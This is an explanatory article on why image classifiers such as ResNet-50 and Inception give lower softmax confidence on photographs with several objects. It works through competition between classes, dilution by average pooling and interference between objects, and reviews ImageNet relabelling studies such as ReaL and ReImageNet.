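# How image classifiers lose confidence on photographs with several objects or conflicting cues

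## How an image classifier names a photograph and states its confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, along with a number between 0 and 1 that states its confidence in that name. Nearly all classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labeled photographs. A photograph of a single object on a plain background usually gets the right name and a high confidence. Confidence tends to fall when the photograph has several objects or an unusual setting, and the name is more often wrong.

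For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran a photograph of a dog playing a guitar through Google's pre-trained Inception network. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The other labels shared the remaining 0.23. Its answer was therefore "electric guitar" at 32% confidence, which was wrong because the guitar in the picture is acoustic.

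The three researchers used the picture to demonstrate LIME, a method for finding out which parts of an input a prediction depends on. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, paints random selections of them grey, and records the class probability for each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to estimate how much each patch raises or lowers the probability. For "electric guitar", it credited the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the network a little more, because a person could understand its mistake. The figures are ten years old and describe one picture, so they don't show what a network of 2026 would answer, though the arithmetic that produced them has hardly changed.

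### From pixels to a probability

The software crops the photograph before classifying it. Most of these networks expect input of one fixed size, and the usual method, described in *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), is to resize the picture until its shorter side measures 256 pixels and then keep the central square of 224 by 224. A photograph in the common 4:3 format becomes 341 by 256 pixels, so the network receives only about 57% of it. This works tolerably well because people tend to put their subject in the middle, which is also why the method became usual, according to *Corner Cases* (2025). However, the crop may still cut off half of a dog at the left edge of a wide picture.

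The remaining image is a table of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The network's successive layers transform this table into features, which are numbers that grow large when some pattern is present. Roughly speaking, early layers detect edges and colours, and later ones detect things like fur or strings. The features keep the picture's rough layout. In ResNet-50, a standard network that many later studies use, the last layer that keeps this layout is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 features in each cell, according to *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism* (Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2022).

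The network now has to get from a grid of features to a single name. The Inception design in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) does this by averaging each feature over the whole grid and passing the averages to a linear layer with 1,000 outputs, one for each class. That layer holds about a million weights, or roughly a thousand per class. Written out, with $h_k$ for the average of feature $k$, the output for class $c$ is

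$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, h_k$$

where the $w_{c,k}$ are the weights that tie each feature to the class and $b_c$ is a constant. The number $z_c$ is the class's logit, its raw score. Logits can be negative or positive and have no fixed scale, so a formula called softmax converts all of them together into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities $p_c$ each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

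Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. In the guitar picture, "electric guitar" had a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" had 0.24, so the logit for "electric guitar" was higher by ln(0.32/0.24), or about 0.29. It was about 0.42 higher than the logit for "Labrador". If the logit for "acoustic guitar" had been 0.3 higher, the network would have named the right instrument.

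Those gaps are small. If the other 999 classes all have equal logits, the leading class needs a logit 6.9 higher than theirs to reach 50% confidence, and 9.1 higher to reach 90%. If only one other class has a logit close to the leader's and the rest are far lower, a lead of 2.2 over that class is enough for 90%.

Confidence in this sense is a share of a fixed total, so it is an imperfect measure of how clearly an object appears. The share can shrink because another class has a high logit (competition), because the object fills only part of the frame and averaging weakens its evidence (dilution), or because something nearby alters the features computed for it (interference). Softmax also has no output for "two things" or "nothing on the list", so a photograph of an object outside the 1,000 classes still gets one of their names, with probabilities that sum to one.

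Training also favors putting all the probability on one label. For each training photograph, the standard procedure computes a penalty, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the recorded label, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the guitar picture had been labeled "acoustic guitar", the penalty would have been $-\ln 0.24$, about 1.43. The penalty reaches zero only when the recorded label has all the probability, leaving none for the dog.

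### One label per photograph

The list of 1,000 classes comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that became the standard test for image classifiers through an annual competition begun in 2010. The competition's classification set has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class). Every photograph has exactly one recorded label.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that labelling every object in more than a million pictures was too expensive. They note that even for a smaller set of 60,000 images, asking people about each of 200 classes in every image would take 80 times the effort of checking one class in each of 150,000 images.

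So the organisers started with a label and looked for pictures to match. They took a class from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups English nouns by meaning, and typed its synonyms into several image search engines. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more pictures. They then gave paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a definition of the class and asked which pictures contained it. The instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects in them. A picture went into the collection if a convincing majority said it contained the class.

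Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the label came from the search query, before anyone looked at the picture. Workers could confirm or reject that label, but they never chose between labels and did not know what the other 999 classes were. Someone who confirmed that a picture contained a strawberry had no reason to mention the apple beside it.

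The recorded label, then, names something that somebody searched for, which is often not what a viewer would notice first. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation photographs from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. In one photograph with the recorded label "computer mouse", their annotators found seven more ImageNet classes: a space bar, a desk, a sweatshirt, a computer keyboard, a cellular telephone, a T-shirt and a window shade. A picture for which more than one class on the list is correct is called a multi-label image. The researchers doubt that a rule to label the dominant object would have solved the problem, because people disagree about which object dominates and many pictures contain several similarly prominent objects.

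The organisers knew that this would make scoring unfair. In their example of the strawberry and the apple, only one fruit is the recorded label, and an algorithm cannot determine which one to name. They therefore let each algorithm submit five names per photograph and counted the photograph as correct if the recorded label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs that are correct by this rule. Top-1 accuracy is the share whose first-ranked class matches the recorded label. If the guitar picture had been in the test with the label "acoustic guitar", Inception's answer would have counted as wrong for top-1 accuracy and correct for top-5.

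Top-5 accuracy also has a flaw. It allows up to four wrong guesses on a photograph with only one object, and Tsipras and colleagues find that this inflates accuracy on such photographs. Top-1 has since become the usual measure, and networks have improved considerably on it. Volkov and colleagues report that EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models they tested, matches the original label on 91% of the validation photographs that contain at least one ImageNet class. Neither measure takes confidence into account, so a correct answer at 32% confidence counts the same as one at 99%.

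### Three kinds of hard picture

Low confidence can come from quite different photographs, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some photographs are difficult because they contain more than one object, even though each object is easy to name. Gkartzonika and colleagues show one photograph with a pug and a tiger cat and another with a soccer ball and a Maltese dog. When the label names only one object, the others are distractors, and a photograph with several distractors is cluttered.

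A classifier can divide its confidence between labels even when a photograph shows only one object. In a documentation example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, GoogLeNet (the 2014 version of Inception) scores a photograph of a dog named Sherlock 55% for "golden retriever" and 40% for "Labrador retriever". The uncertainty is about the dog's breed. ImageNet's labels make this kind of uncertainty more likely because they include 120 dog breeds and pairs as close as "seacoast" and "promontory" or "miniature poodle" and "toy poodle".

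A photograph may show one clear object in a setting that suggests another class. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built an extreme example by training a small classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Classifiers can also fail when an object's usual setting is missing. Gkartzonika and colleagues found that VGG-16, an older standard network, seemed to recognise rugby balls mostly by the pitch and the players, and failed on balls photographed without them.

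A photograph can belong under more than one of these headings. The guitar picture belongs under the first two because it has two clear objects, one of which is also hard to identify. *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) reports a similar case, in which Inception V3, a later version of the network, classifies a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten. "Cocker spaniel" comes first with almost 57% and "toy poodle" second with 8%. "Persian cat", the correct name for the kitten, is in sixteenth place with about 0.5%, and every class ranked above it is a breed of dog. The kitten's class therefore received very little of the roughly 43% that did not go to "cocker spaniel", which a reader could not tell from the photograph and the top score alone.

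A second name in the ranking doesn't prove that the photograph contains a second object. In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's inventors, Inception ranks "tree frog" first for a picture of a frog, followed by "pool table" and "balloon". The picture has no pool table, but the frog's eyes and hands look a little like billiard balls on green cloth, and a red heart looks like a balloon.

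### Multi-label classification and object detection

Much of the difficulty so far comes from asking for only one name. A multi-label classifier instead estimates separately whether each class is present. It usually replaces softmax with a formula applied to each logit separately, $p_c = 1/(1+e^{-z_c})$, so the probabilities no longer have to sum to one. For the guitar picture, "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador" could both have a probability of 0.95. To train such a classifier, somebody must record which classes are present in each training picture and, ideally, which are absent.

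An object detector also locates objects, drawing a box around each one it finds and giving every box its own class and score. The ImageNet competition added a detection task in 2013, with 200 classes and complete annotations for the test pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues collected some of the photographs with searches such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo", which return whole scenes, and removed older pictures in which the target filled more than half the frame. The average object takes up 17% of the picture in the detection set, compared with 36% in the single-label set. Detection is also scored differently. A detector loses marks for objects it misses and for boxes around things that are not there, and in most cases a box counts only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together.

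A detector can report both the dog and the guitar, but a single-label classifier has to divide one unit of probability between them. The same classifier can become far more confident when someone crops the picture to one object or masks the rest, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the scoring is at fault, because the benchmark recorded only one object and marks the network wrong for naming another that is also in the picture. Another is that the low confidence is correct, since a picture with two valid names gives no grounds for certainty about either. A third explanation, less favorable to the network, is that it mixes objects up, so that its features for one object carry traces of the object next to it. The network may also rely on the scene and lose confidence when the surroundings do not fit the object.

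## Why confidence falls when a second object enters the picture

Softmax confidence is a fraction, so it falls when the denominator grows or the numerator shrinks. Adding a dog to a photograph of a guitar can increase the denominator by raising the dog class's logit. This is competition, and it doesn't change the guitar's logit. The numerator depends only on the guitar's logit, so it shrinks when dilution or interference lowers that logit.

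The difference matters for the dispute about why cropping helps. A network that loses confidence through competition alone still recognises the guitar as well as it did before, so any fault must be in how it reports its answer or how the benchmark scores it. With interference, the network's features for the guitar have changed. If the network relies on the scene, the guitar's logit should also change when the surroundings do, because they supplied some of the evidence for the guitar.

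### Competition

Treat "guitar" and "dog" as single classes, and suppose that the guitar's logit is 10, the dog's is 9.8 and the other 998 classes are at 0. Softmax then gives the guitar

$$p = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{9.8}+998\,e^{0}} = \frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026+18{,}034+998} \approx 0.54$$

and the dog gets 0.44. Now set the dog's logit to 0 and change nothing else. The denominator drops from 41,058 to 23,025, and the guitar's probability rises to 0.96. Its logit is 10 in both cases.

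A better photograph would not raise the classifier's confidence much. If sharper focus added 10 to both logits, the guitar's probability would go from 0.54 to 0.55, because its logit would still be only 0.2 higher than the dog's. A classifier can therefore give two objects probabilities near one half even when both are easy to recognise.

The competition explanation can also be tested with the probabilities. If masking the dog removes its class's share $q$ of the total without changing any other logit, every remaining probability grows by the factor $1/(1-q)$. In the picture of the dog playing a guitar, removing the Labrador's share of 0.21 would raise "electric guitar" from 0.32 to 0.32/0.79, or about 0.41. Some of the 0.23 that went to lower-ranked labels probably belonged to other breeds of dog. Even if all of it did and masking removed that too, "electric guitar" would reach only 0.57,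 because "acoustic guitar" would still compete with it. If masking the dog raised "electric guitar" to 0.90, competition from the dog could not be the full explanation.

### Dilution

Dilution comes from average pooling, the step that averages each feature over the grid before the linear layer. Write $h_{k,i}$ for feature $k$ at position $i$ and $N$ for the number of positions (49 in a 7 by 7 grid). Averaging and the linear layer both consist of sums, so their order makes no difference. Applying the linear layer, with its weights $w_{c,k}$ and constant $b_c$, at each position first and averaging afterwards gives the same logit for class $c$:

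$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{c,i}, \qquad s_{c,i} = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,h_{k,i}$$

The evidence for class $c$ at position $i$, written $s_{c,i}$, is the logit the class would get if the whole picture looked like that position. The class's actual logit is the mean of its evidence over all positions in the picture.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses this rearrangement to map the regions that support a given class. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applies it to all classes at once, so every position in the grid gets its own top-ranked class.

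Now let the guitar fill the left half of a picture and the dog the right half. Each has evidence of 12 for its own class at every position it covers and none elsewhere, and all other classes have no evidence anywhere. Averaging gives the guitar a logit of (12 + 0)/2 = 6, and the dog also gets 6. The guitar's probability is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{6}+998} = \frac{403}{403+403+998} \approx 0.22$$

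Masking the dog lowers its logit to 0 but leaves the guitar's at 6, because the masked half still counts in the average. The guitar's probability is then 0.29. Cropping the image to the guitar makes it fill the frame, which raises its logit to 12 and its probability to 0.99.

How much of the guitar's lost confidence is due to competition and how much to dilution depends on which is undone first. Undoing competition first, as above, attributes 7 points to competition and 70 to dilution. If both objects could instead have their full evidence of 12 while they shared the picture, the guitar would get 0.50, and removing the dog would then raise it to 0.99. In that order, dilution accounts for 28 points and competition for 49.

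In this example, a guitar that fills half the frame has a logit of 6 whether it is beside a dog or a blank wall, so the dog does not cause the dilution. The dog only adds a competing class. Dilution and competition tend to occur together because a photographer has to step back to fit both objects in.

The effect is severe for small objects. If a guitar provides evidence of 12 at each position it covers and nothing else is in the picture, it must cover 29 of the 49 positions for confidence to reach 50%. If it covers 10, confidence is about 1%. Objects in ImageNet's single-label set cover 36% of the picture on average, and at that size 90% confidence requires evidence of about 25 per position. Real networks are often that confident, so either their evidence is stronger than 12 or some of it comes from positions outside the object.

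The example is a simplified model, and it relies on several assumptions:

- Each position responds only to the object in it, with equal strength across the whole object.
- The dog's half of the picture holds no evidence for the guitar, and a mask holds no evidence for any class.
- The other 998 classes stay at 0 throughout.
- Enlarging the guitar leaves its evidence at 12 per position.
- The network uses average pooling followed by a single linear layer.

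The last of these is true of many networks, and the others are only approximations. For instance, a classifier shown an empty stretch of wall still computes logits for 1,000 kinds of object and, as Karjauv points out, sometimes assigns one of them a high probability.

Karjauv's measurements suggest that averaging hides evidence the network has detected. He ran five ImageNet classifiers on the validation pictures and checked which class ranked first at each position in the grid before pooling. In about 94% of pictures, the recorded class ranked first at one or more positions inside the object's box, while top-1 accuracy for the whole picture was between 78% and 85%. The gap was wider on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for standard classifiers. ResNet-50 classified 7% of those pictures correctly, but the correct class ranked first somewhere in the grid in 39%.

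These figures are biased in favor of the dilution account, because a grid has dozens of positions and only one has to be correct. On the ordinary validation pictures, ResNet-50 ranked the recorded class first at only about a third of the positions that overlapped the object's box. A single correct position may be correct by chance, and better pooling would not necessarily have identified it.

Karjauv also trained networks from scratch on artificial pictures with three to five geometric symbols each, and labeled each picture with one of its symbols, chosen at random. Top-1 accuracy was about 26%, which is what a network would get by guessing one of the visible symbols. Yet ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, assigned a correct symbol to 94% of the positions that contained one. A small transformer with a light training recipe reached 63%. So a network can identify most of what is in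 a crowded picture, position by position, and still have no good way to choose a single label. However, flat symbols are much easier to tell apart than a dog and the guitar in its lap.

### Interference

In most networks, the evidence for the guitar depends on what is nearby as well as on the guitar itself. The model above leaves out this effect, called interference, in which another object or the background changes the features computed for an object.

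In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each layer computes a feature from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 positions. A feature's receptive field is the area of the picture it depends on. This area is 5 by 5 pixels after two 3 by 3 layers and 7 by 7 after three, and it grows faster when layers shrink the grid. By the end of a deep network, the receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap heavily, so a position centred on the guitar's neck also responds to the paw resting on it.

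A transformer, by contrast, cuts the picture into patches and, in each layer, updates every patch's features with a weighted average of features from all the patches. In this operation, called attention, the layer computes the weights from the features themselves. The patches can be any distance apart, so a guitar patch can take up features of a dog at the opposite edge of the picture. *[CLS] is Not Enough* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the result semantic entanglement: a patch's features mix the object with irrelevant context or with other objects.

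Suppose that in the picture with two halves, the dog interferes with the guitar by lowering its evidence from 12 to 10 at each position. The guitar's logit then falls from 6 to 5, and its probability in the whole picture is 0.10 instead of 0.22. Masking the dog restores the evidence, so the logit returns to 6 and the probability rises to 0.29. The probability rises partly because the dog no longer competes with the guitar and partly because it no longer interferes with the guitar's evidence.

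The dog can also raise the guitar's evidence. If that evidence rose from 12 to 14, the guitar's logit would be 7, and masking the dog would lower it. Mixing may also counteract dilution. In the two attention-based networks that Karjauv tested, the recorded class ranked first at some position outside the object's box in about 90% of pictures, but in only 36–38% once a mask covered the object. Positions outside the object apparently receive evidence from it, so they add to the average instead of lowering it.

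### Attention pooling and other ways to combine the grid

Average pooling gives every position the same weight. Attention pooling lets the network choose the weights for each picture. In simplified form, the logit becomes

$$z_c = \sum_i a_i\, s_{c,i}$$

where the weights $a_i$ are never negative and sum to 1. Average pooling is the special case in which each $a_i$ equals $1/N$.

Small shifts in the weights can change the probabilities a lot. If the guitar's half of the picture receives 60% of the weight instead of 50%, the guitar's logit is 7.2 and the dog's is 4.8. The guitar's probability rises from 0.22 to 0.54, and the dog's falls to 0.05. With 90% of the weight, the guitar's probability is 0.98. Attention pooling can therefore give a confident answer about a picture with two objects, but only by assigning a probability near zero to whichever object gets less weight.

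Attention pooling can avoid dilution, but it isn't guaranteed to. Many transformers add an extra set of features that gathers information from the image patches by attention, and they base the final decision only on this summary. One of them is the transformer in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. According to Wang and colleagues, training makes CLIP's summary capture the dominant content of the picture, so it often misses small or partly hidden objects. They also find that the summary's attention is diffuse and frequently misses objects in the foreground.

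A cruder alternative, max pooling, keeps only the highest evidence for each class. In the two-halves picture, both objects would have a logit of 12 and the guitar would get 0.50, or 0.99 with the dog masked. Max pooling therefore removes the dilution but none of the competition. It suits tasks where the network should list everything it finds. Wang and colleagues took methods designed to outline objects, kept the highest patch score for each class, and got results competitive with methods built for multi-label pictures.

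The choice between average and max pooling seems to matter less for naming one object. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with each, and the top-1 errors on ImageNet were 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling. They argue that average pooling trains a network to respond to the full extent of an object, because every weak position lowers the mean, while max pooling encourages it to find one distinctive part. A network trained with average pooling may thus learn to compensate for some of the dilution. They measured errors on pictures that mostly have one large subject, so their comparison could easily miss a loss of confidence on crowded ones.

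### The logit test

Comparing the network's logits on two versions of the picture can show which mechanism is at work. The first version is the whole picture, and the second is the same picture with the dog masked in place. The logits to compare are those of the target (the guitar), the distractor (the dog) and an unrelated class such as "teapot". The dog is masked rather than cropped out because cropping also enlarges the guitar, which undoes dilution and may change the features.

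The quantities to compare are the guitar's logit and its log-odds against the teapot, which are

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{guitar}}}{p_{\text{teapot}}} = z_{\text{guitar}} - z_{\text{teapot}}$$

Pure competition leaves a class's logit and its log-odds against a third class unchanged. In the first example, the guitar's logit and its log-odds against the teapot are both 10 with or without the dog, but its confidence is 0.54 with the dog and 0.96 without it.

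The log-odds are a check on the guitar's logit. A large grey mask might lower all 1,000 logits by the same amount, which would change the guitar's logit without changing any probability. Subtracting the third class's logit from the guitar's cancels such a shift. The comparison can mislead if the mask happens to look like the third class, here a teapot, so it is safer to repeat it with several third classes.

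Some studies use the same word for a different quantity. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds of a class against all the others combined, to compare crops whose probabilities are all close to 100%. That measure suits its purpose but would fail here because the other classes include the dog. In the competition example, it rises from 0.15 to 3.09 when the dog's logit goes to 0.

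The table below shows the guitar's logit and, in brackets, its confidence when each mechanism acts alone. I chose the numbers so that all three start at the same confidence. In the dilution row, the guitar has evidence of 10 at each position, covers about 70% of the frame and shares it with something that is not one of the classes. In the interference row, the distractor lowers the guitar's logit but does not get a high logit itself.

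| Mechanism | Whole picture | Distractor masked in place | Crop to the guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 10 (0.54) | 10 (0.96) | 10 (0.96) |
| Dilution | 7.05 (0.54) | 7.05 (0.54) | 10 (0.96) |
| Interference | 7.05 (0.54) | 10 (0.96) | 10 (0.96) |

Cropping raises confidence from 0.54 to 0.96 in every row, so confidence before and after a crop cannot distinguish dilution, competition and interference. Masking in place would distinguish dilution from the other two, but telling competition from interference requires the logits.

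A changed logit does not always mean interference. The masked region may have supplied direct evidence for the target, as a monitor might for the class "computer keyboard". Masking the monitor would then lower the keyboard's logit even if the features at the keyboard's positions stayed the same. Attention pooling causes a similar problem because its weights sum to 1. Covering the dog can shift weight to the guitar and raise the guitar's logit without changing the guitar's features.

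Researchers can use the grid to avoid both problems, at least for networks with average pooling. They can average the guitar's evidence over the guitar's positions only, once with the dog visible and once with it masked. A difference between the two averages is interference. The gap between the average with the dog visible and the logit for the whole picture shows how much the other positions dilute the guitar's evidence, and measuring it requires no crop.

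Karjauv did something close to this by masking everything outside the object's box. The share of positions on the object where the recorded class ranked first fell only from 33.7% to 33.5% for ResNet-50, and changed by less than two points for the other four networks. On average, then, the background had little effect on whether the recorded class ranked first at the object's own positions. It could still interfere strongly in particular pictures, since gains and losses cancel in an average, a logit can change a good deal without changing the ranking, and many backgrounds contain no competing object.

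### Why softmax values alone are not enough

A reader could calculate the differences between logits, and the log-odds, from a complete list of the 1,000 probabilities, but studies tend to publish only the probability of one class, or of the top few, to two decimals. The teapot in the competition example has a probability of about 0.00002, which rounds to zero at that precision.

Changes in the largest logit are also hard to see when confidence is already very high. If all other logits are 0, logits of 15 and 20 both give a confidence that rounds to 1.00. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes this as a major drawback of softmax at limited decimal precision.

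Confidence can even rise while the evidence gets weaker. Suppose masking the dog lowers its logit from 9.8 to 0 but also damages the guitar slightly, lowering the guitar's logit from 10 to 9. Confidence in the guitar still rises from 0.54 to 0.89. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found a related pattern in a network for handwritten digits. Images altered to fool the network tended to have lower logits overall, and the paper suggests that it is easier to reach a high softmax value by lowering the logits of the other classes than by raising the logit of the intended one.

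An unchanged confidence is also ambiguous. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) uses pictures that may contain several kinds of object, and reports a mean softmax value for dogs of 58.0% without masks and 57.6% with masks meant to keep only the dog. Perhaps the rest of the picture had no effect, or perhaps removing competing objects raised confidence about as much as the masks otherwise lowered it. *ImageNet-Hard* prints confidence scores beside its zoomed pictures, but readers can likewise see only that the answer changed, not why.

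It also helps to record more than the top two logits, because a distractor may affect the output without ranking near the top. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top two logits revealed little about a scene's background, but a larger, still modest number could often be used to predict details such as the number or color of background objects well above chance.

### Studies that measure logits

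The published experiment closest to the logit test is probably one by Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which each position receives input from only a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. BagNet computes evidence for each square and averages it, so it implements the dilution model, and objects farther apart than one square cannot interfere with each other. The version with 33-pixel squares still reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that a network can classify most of these pictures without combining distant parts.

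Brendel and Bethge then tested how far ordinary networks behave like BagNet. They masked patches of a picture one at a time, added up the resulting changes in the class's logit, and compared the sum with the change from masking them all together. In BagNet the two are equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they agreed closely for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. The agreement was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, because those networks do more to combine distant parts of a picture.

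The experiment used a regular pattern of squares that covered about a quarter of each picture, so it did not isolate one object from another. It measured agreement with a correlation, which would be perfect even if the joint change were always half the sum of the separate changes. The experiment is good evidence that distant regions interact in deep networks, but it gives little indication of how much a dog in a photograph lowers a classifier's confidence in the label "guitar".

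In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) showed five networks pairs of whole objects (bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes), one above the other. They compared each unit's response to a pair with the sum of its responses to the two objects alone. A slope of 0.5 means the response to the pair is the average of the two single responses. The slope was 0.576 in the last layer of ResNet-50, whose 1,000 units are the logits. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) had earlier found a slope of 0.60 for pairs in a late layer of VGG-16, and 0.42 for groups of three, where exact averaging would give 0.33.

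Average pooling doesn't predict these slopes for this design, even though they look like dilution. A guitar shown alone kept the place it had in the pair, so it filled the same part of the frame both times. If the blank areas hold no evidence, pooling makes the logit for the pair equal to the sum of the two single logits, which gives a slope of 1. A slope near 0.5 can also have a trivial cause. Jacob and colleagues got exactly 0.5 from an untrained network because it responded to every picture in almost the same way. Any response that a unit shares across pictures will pull the slope toward 0.5. The slope for the logits therefore can't establish on its own that objects shown together alter each other's features, though Mocz and colleagues, who also compared whole patterns of responses, conclude that they do.

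Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used a classifier that avoids both competition and dilution. It is multi-label, so the classes do not compete, and it uses max pooling, so a small object's features are not averaged away. They erased one object at a time from everyday photographs, filled the hole with generated background, and compared the class scores before and after. In 34% of cases, averaged over the classes, a class scored lower when some other object was erased than when the class's own object was erased. Neither competition nor dilution can explain that. Interference might, but so might direct evidence from the erased object, because the classifier's last layer combines features from anywhere in the picture.

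## The view that the fault lies in scoring each photograph by one label

People who blame the scoring hold that many predictions marked wrong on crowded photographs correctly name an object other than the labelled one, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog and a guitar labelled "guitar". They propose permissive scoring, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label for the picture.

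How much single-label scoring matters depends on how many photographs have a second valid label and how many apparent errors are in fact valid labels. ImageNet's original records don't show either number, so several teams have relabelled the photographs.

### The relabelling studies of 2020

Annotators cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind, so relabelling usually starts with a shorter list. Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation pictures, ten per class, and combined each picture's recorded label with the top five predictions from each of ten networks, which gave about 14 candidate labels per picture. Paid online workers judged each label separately, which typically cut the list to fewer than five. Other workers then saw the remaining labels together, chose one for each distinct object and identified the main object.

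The researchers found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures. On those pictures, top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower for every network. When the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture, the gap between multi-object and single-object pictures almost disappeared. This is probably the best evidence for the scoring view. The view is also supported by the workers' choices of main object, because in 650 of the 2,156 pictures most workers chose something other than the recorded label. For instance, a military uniform, which is also an ImageNet class, fills most of some pictures labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet).

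In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reviewed the labels of all 50,000 validation pictures. They took candidate labels from six networks, whose combined predictions had included 97% of the right labels on a trial set labelled by five experts. If all the networks agreed with the recorded label, the team kept it without further checks. People checked only the remaining 24,889 pictures. Five workers judged each candidate label, and a statistical model combined their answers, allowing for each worker's error rate.

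The new labels, known as ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), name many second objects. One picture labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit. Other pictures showed one object under the wrong name, such as a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". ReaL also accepts either name where ImageNet has two classes for the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The team dropped 3,163 pictures that were left with no label, and gave the other 46,837 a total of 57,553 labels.

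Permissive scoring on the ReaL labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 82.9%. Noisy Student, the most accurate single network in the study, rose from 88.4% to 90.6%. ImageNet's own labels scored 90.0% by the same standard, so the best networks of 2020 were already slightly more accurate than those labels. The original and ReaL accuracies aren't perfectly comparable because the ReaL figures leave out the dropped pictures.

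Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on the same problem with five trained labellers instead of an online crowd. The labellers recorded every valid class for 40,000 pictures, half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a later test set built to resemble the original.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the mistakes that remained under the labels of Shankar and colleagues, where a prediction counted as wrong only if it matched none of the classes recorded for the photograph. A panel of five people reviewed 676 of these mistakes and decided that 298, or 44%, were correct predictions, unclear cases or pictures with bad labels. This suggests that even careful relabelling misses valid answers. But the panel upheld the other 378 mistakes and considered about 40% of those major.

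### The full relabelling of 2026

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, the relabelled validation set that includes the computer mouse with seven other objects around it. They trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50. None was an expert in the subjects pictured, although the group included geology specialists and dog and car enthusiasts. The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes and tried to assign each group to an annotator who knew a little about it.

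Before labelling anything, an annotator looked through the pictures in a class and wrote a working definition, because ImageNet's class names were not a reliable guide to their contents. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotators then drew a box around each object and named it. They could accept or ignore suggested boxes from an object detector and the 20 top-ranked names from a version of CLIP. The boxes also let the team test networks on crops of single objects.

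Some corrections required research. The annotators changed the label "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Most people could not tell the two snakes apart. Other errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier."

The team found more than one valid class in 16,666 pictures (33.3%). It considers the original label wrong in about 12% of pictures. Of these, 1,886 (3.8% of all pictures) show nothing from the list of 1,000 classes, so no answer could be right. The other 4,150 (8.3%) show at least one listed class but not the recorded one. A second check of the labels was still under way at publication, though the team expected only minor changes.

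### Why the estimates differ

Earlier estimates of the share of multi-label photographs were all much lower. The table lists them as Volkov and colleagues give them, along with an estimate from Northcutt and colleagues' 2021 study of label errors.

| Study | Pictures behind the estimate | Multi-label share |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 (people checked 24,889) | 14.9% |
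| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% |

The 11.0% comes from an unusual set of pictures and can't be generalized to the rest. The network EVA-02 matches the recorded label on only 63% of them, compared with 91% of the whole validation set.

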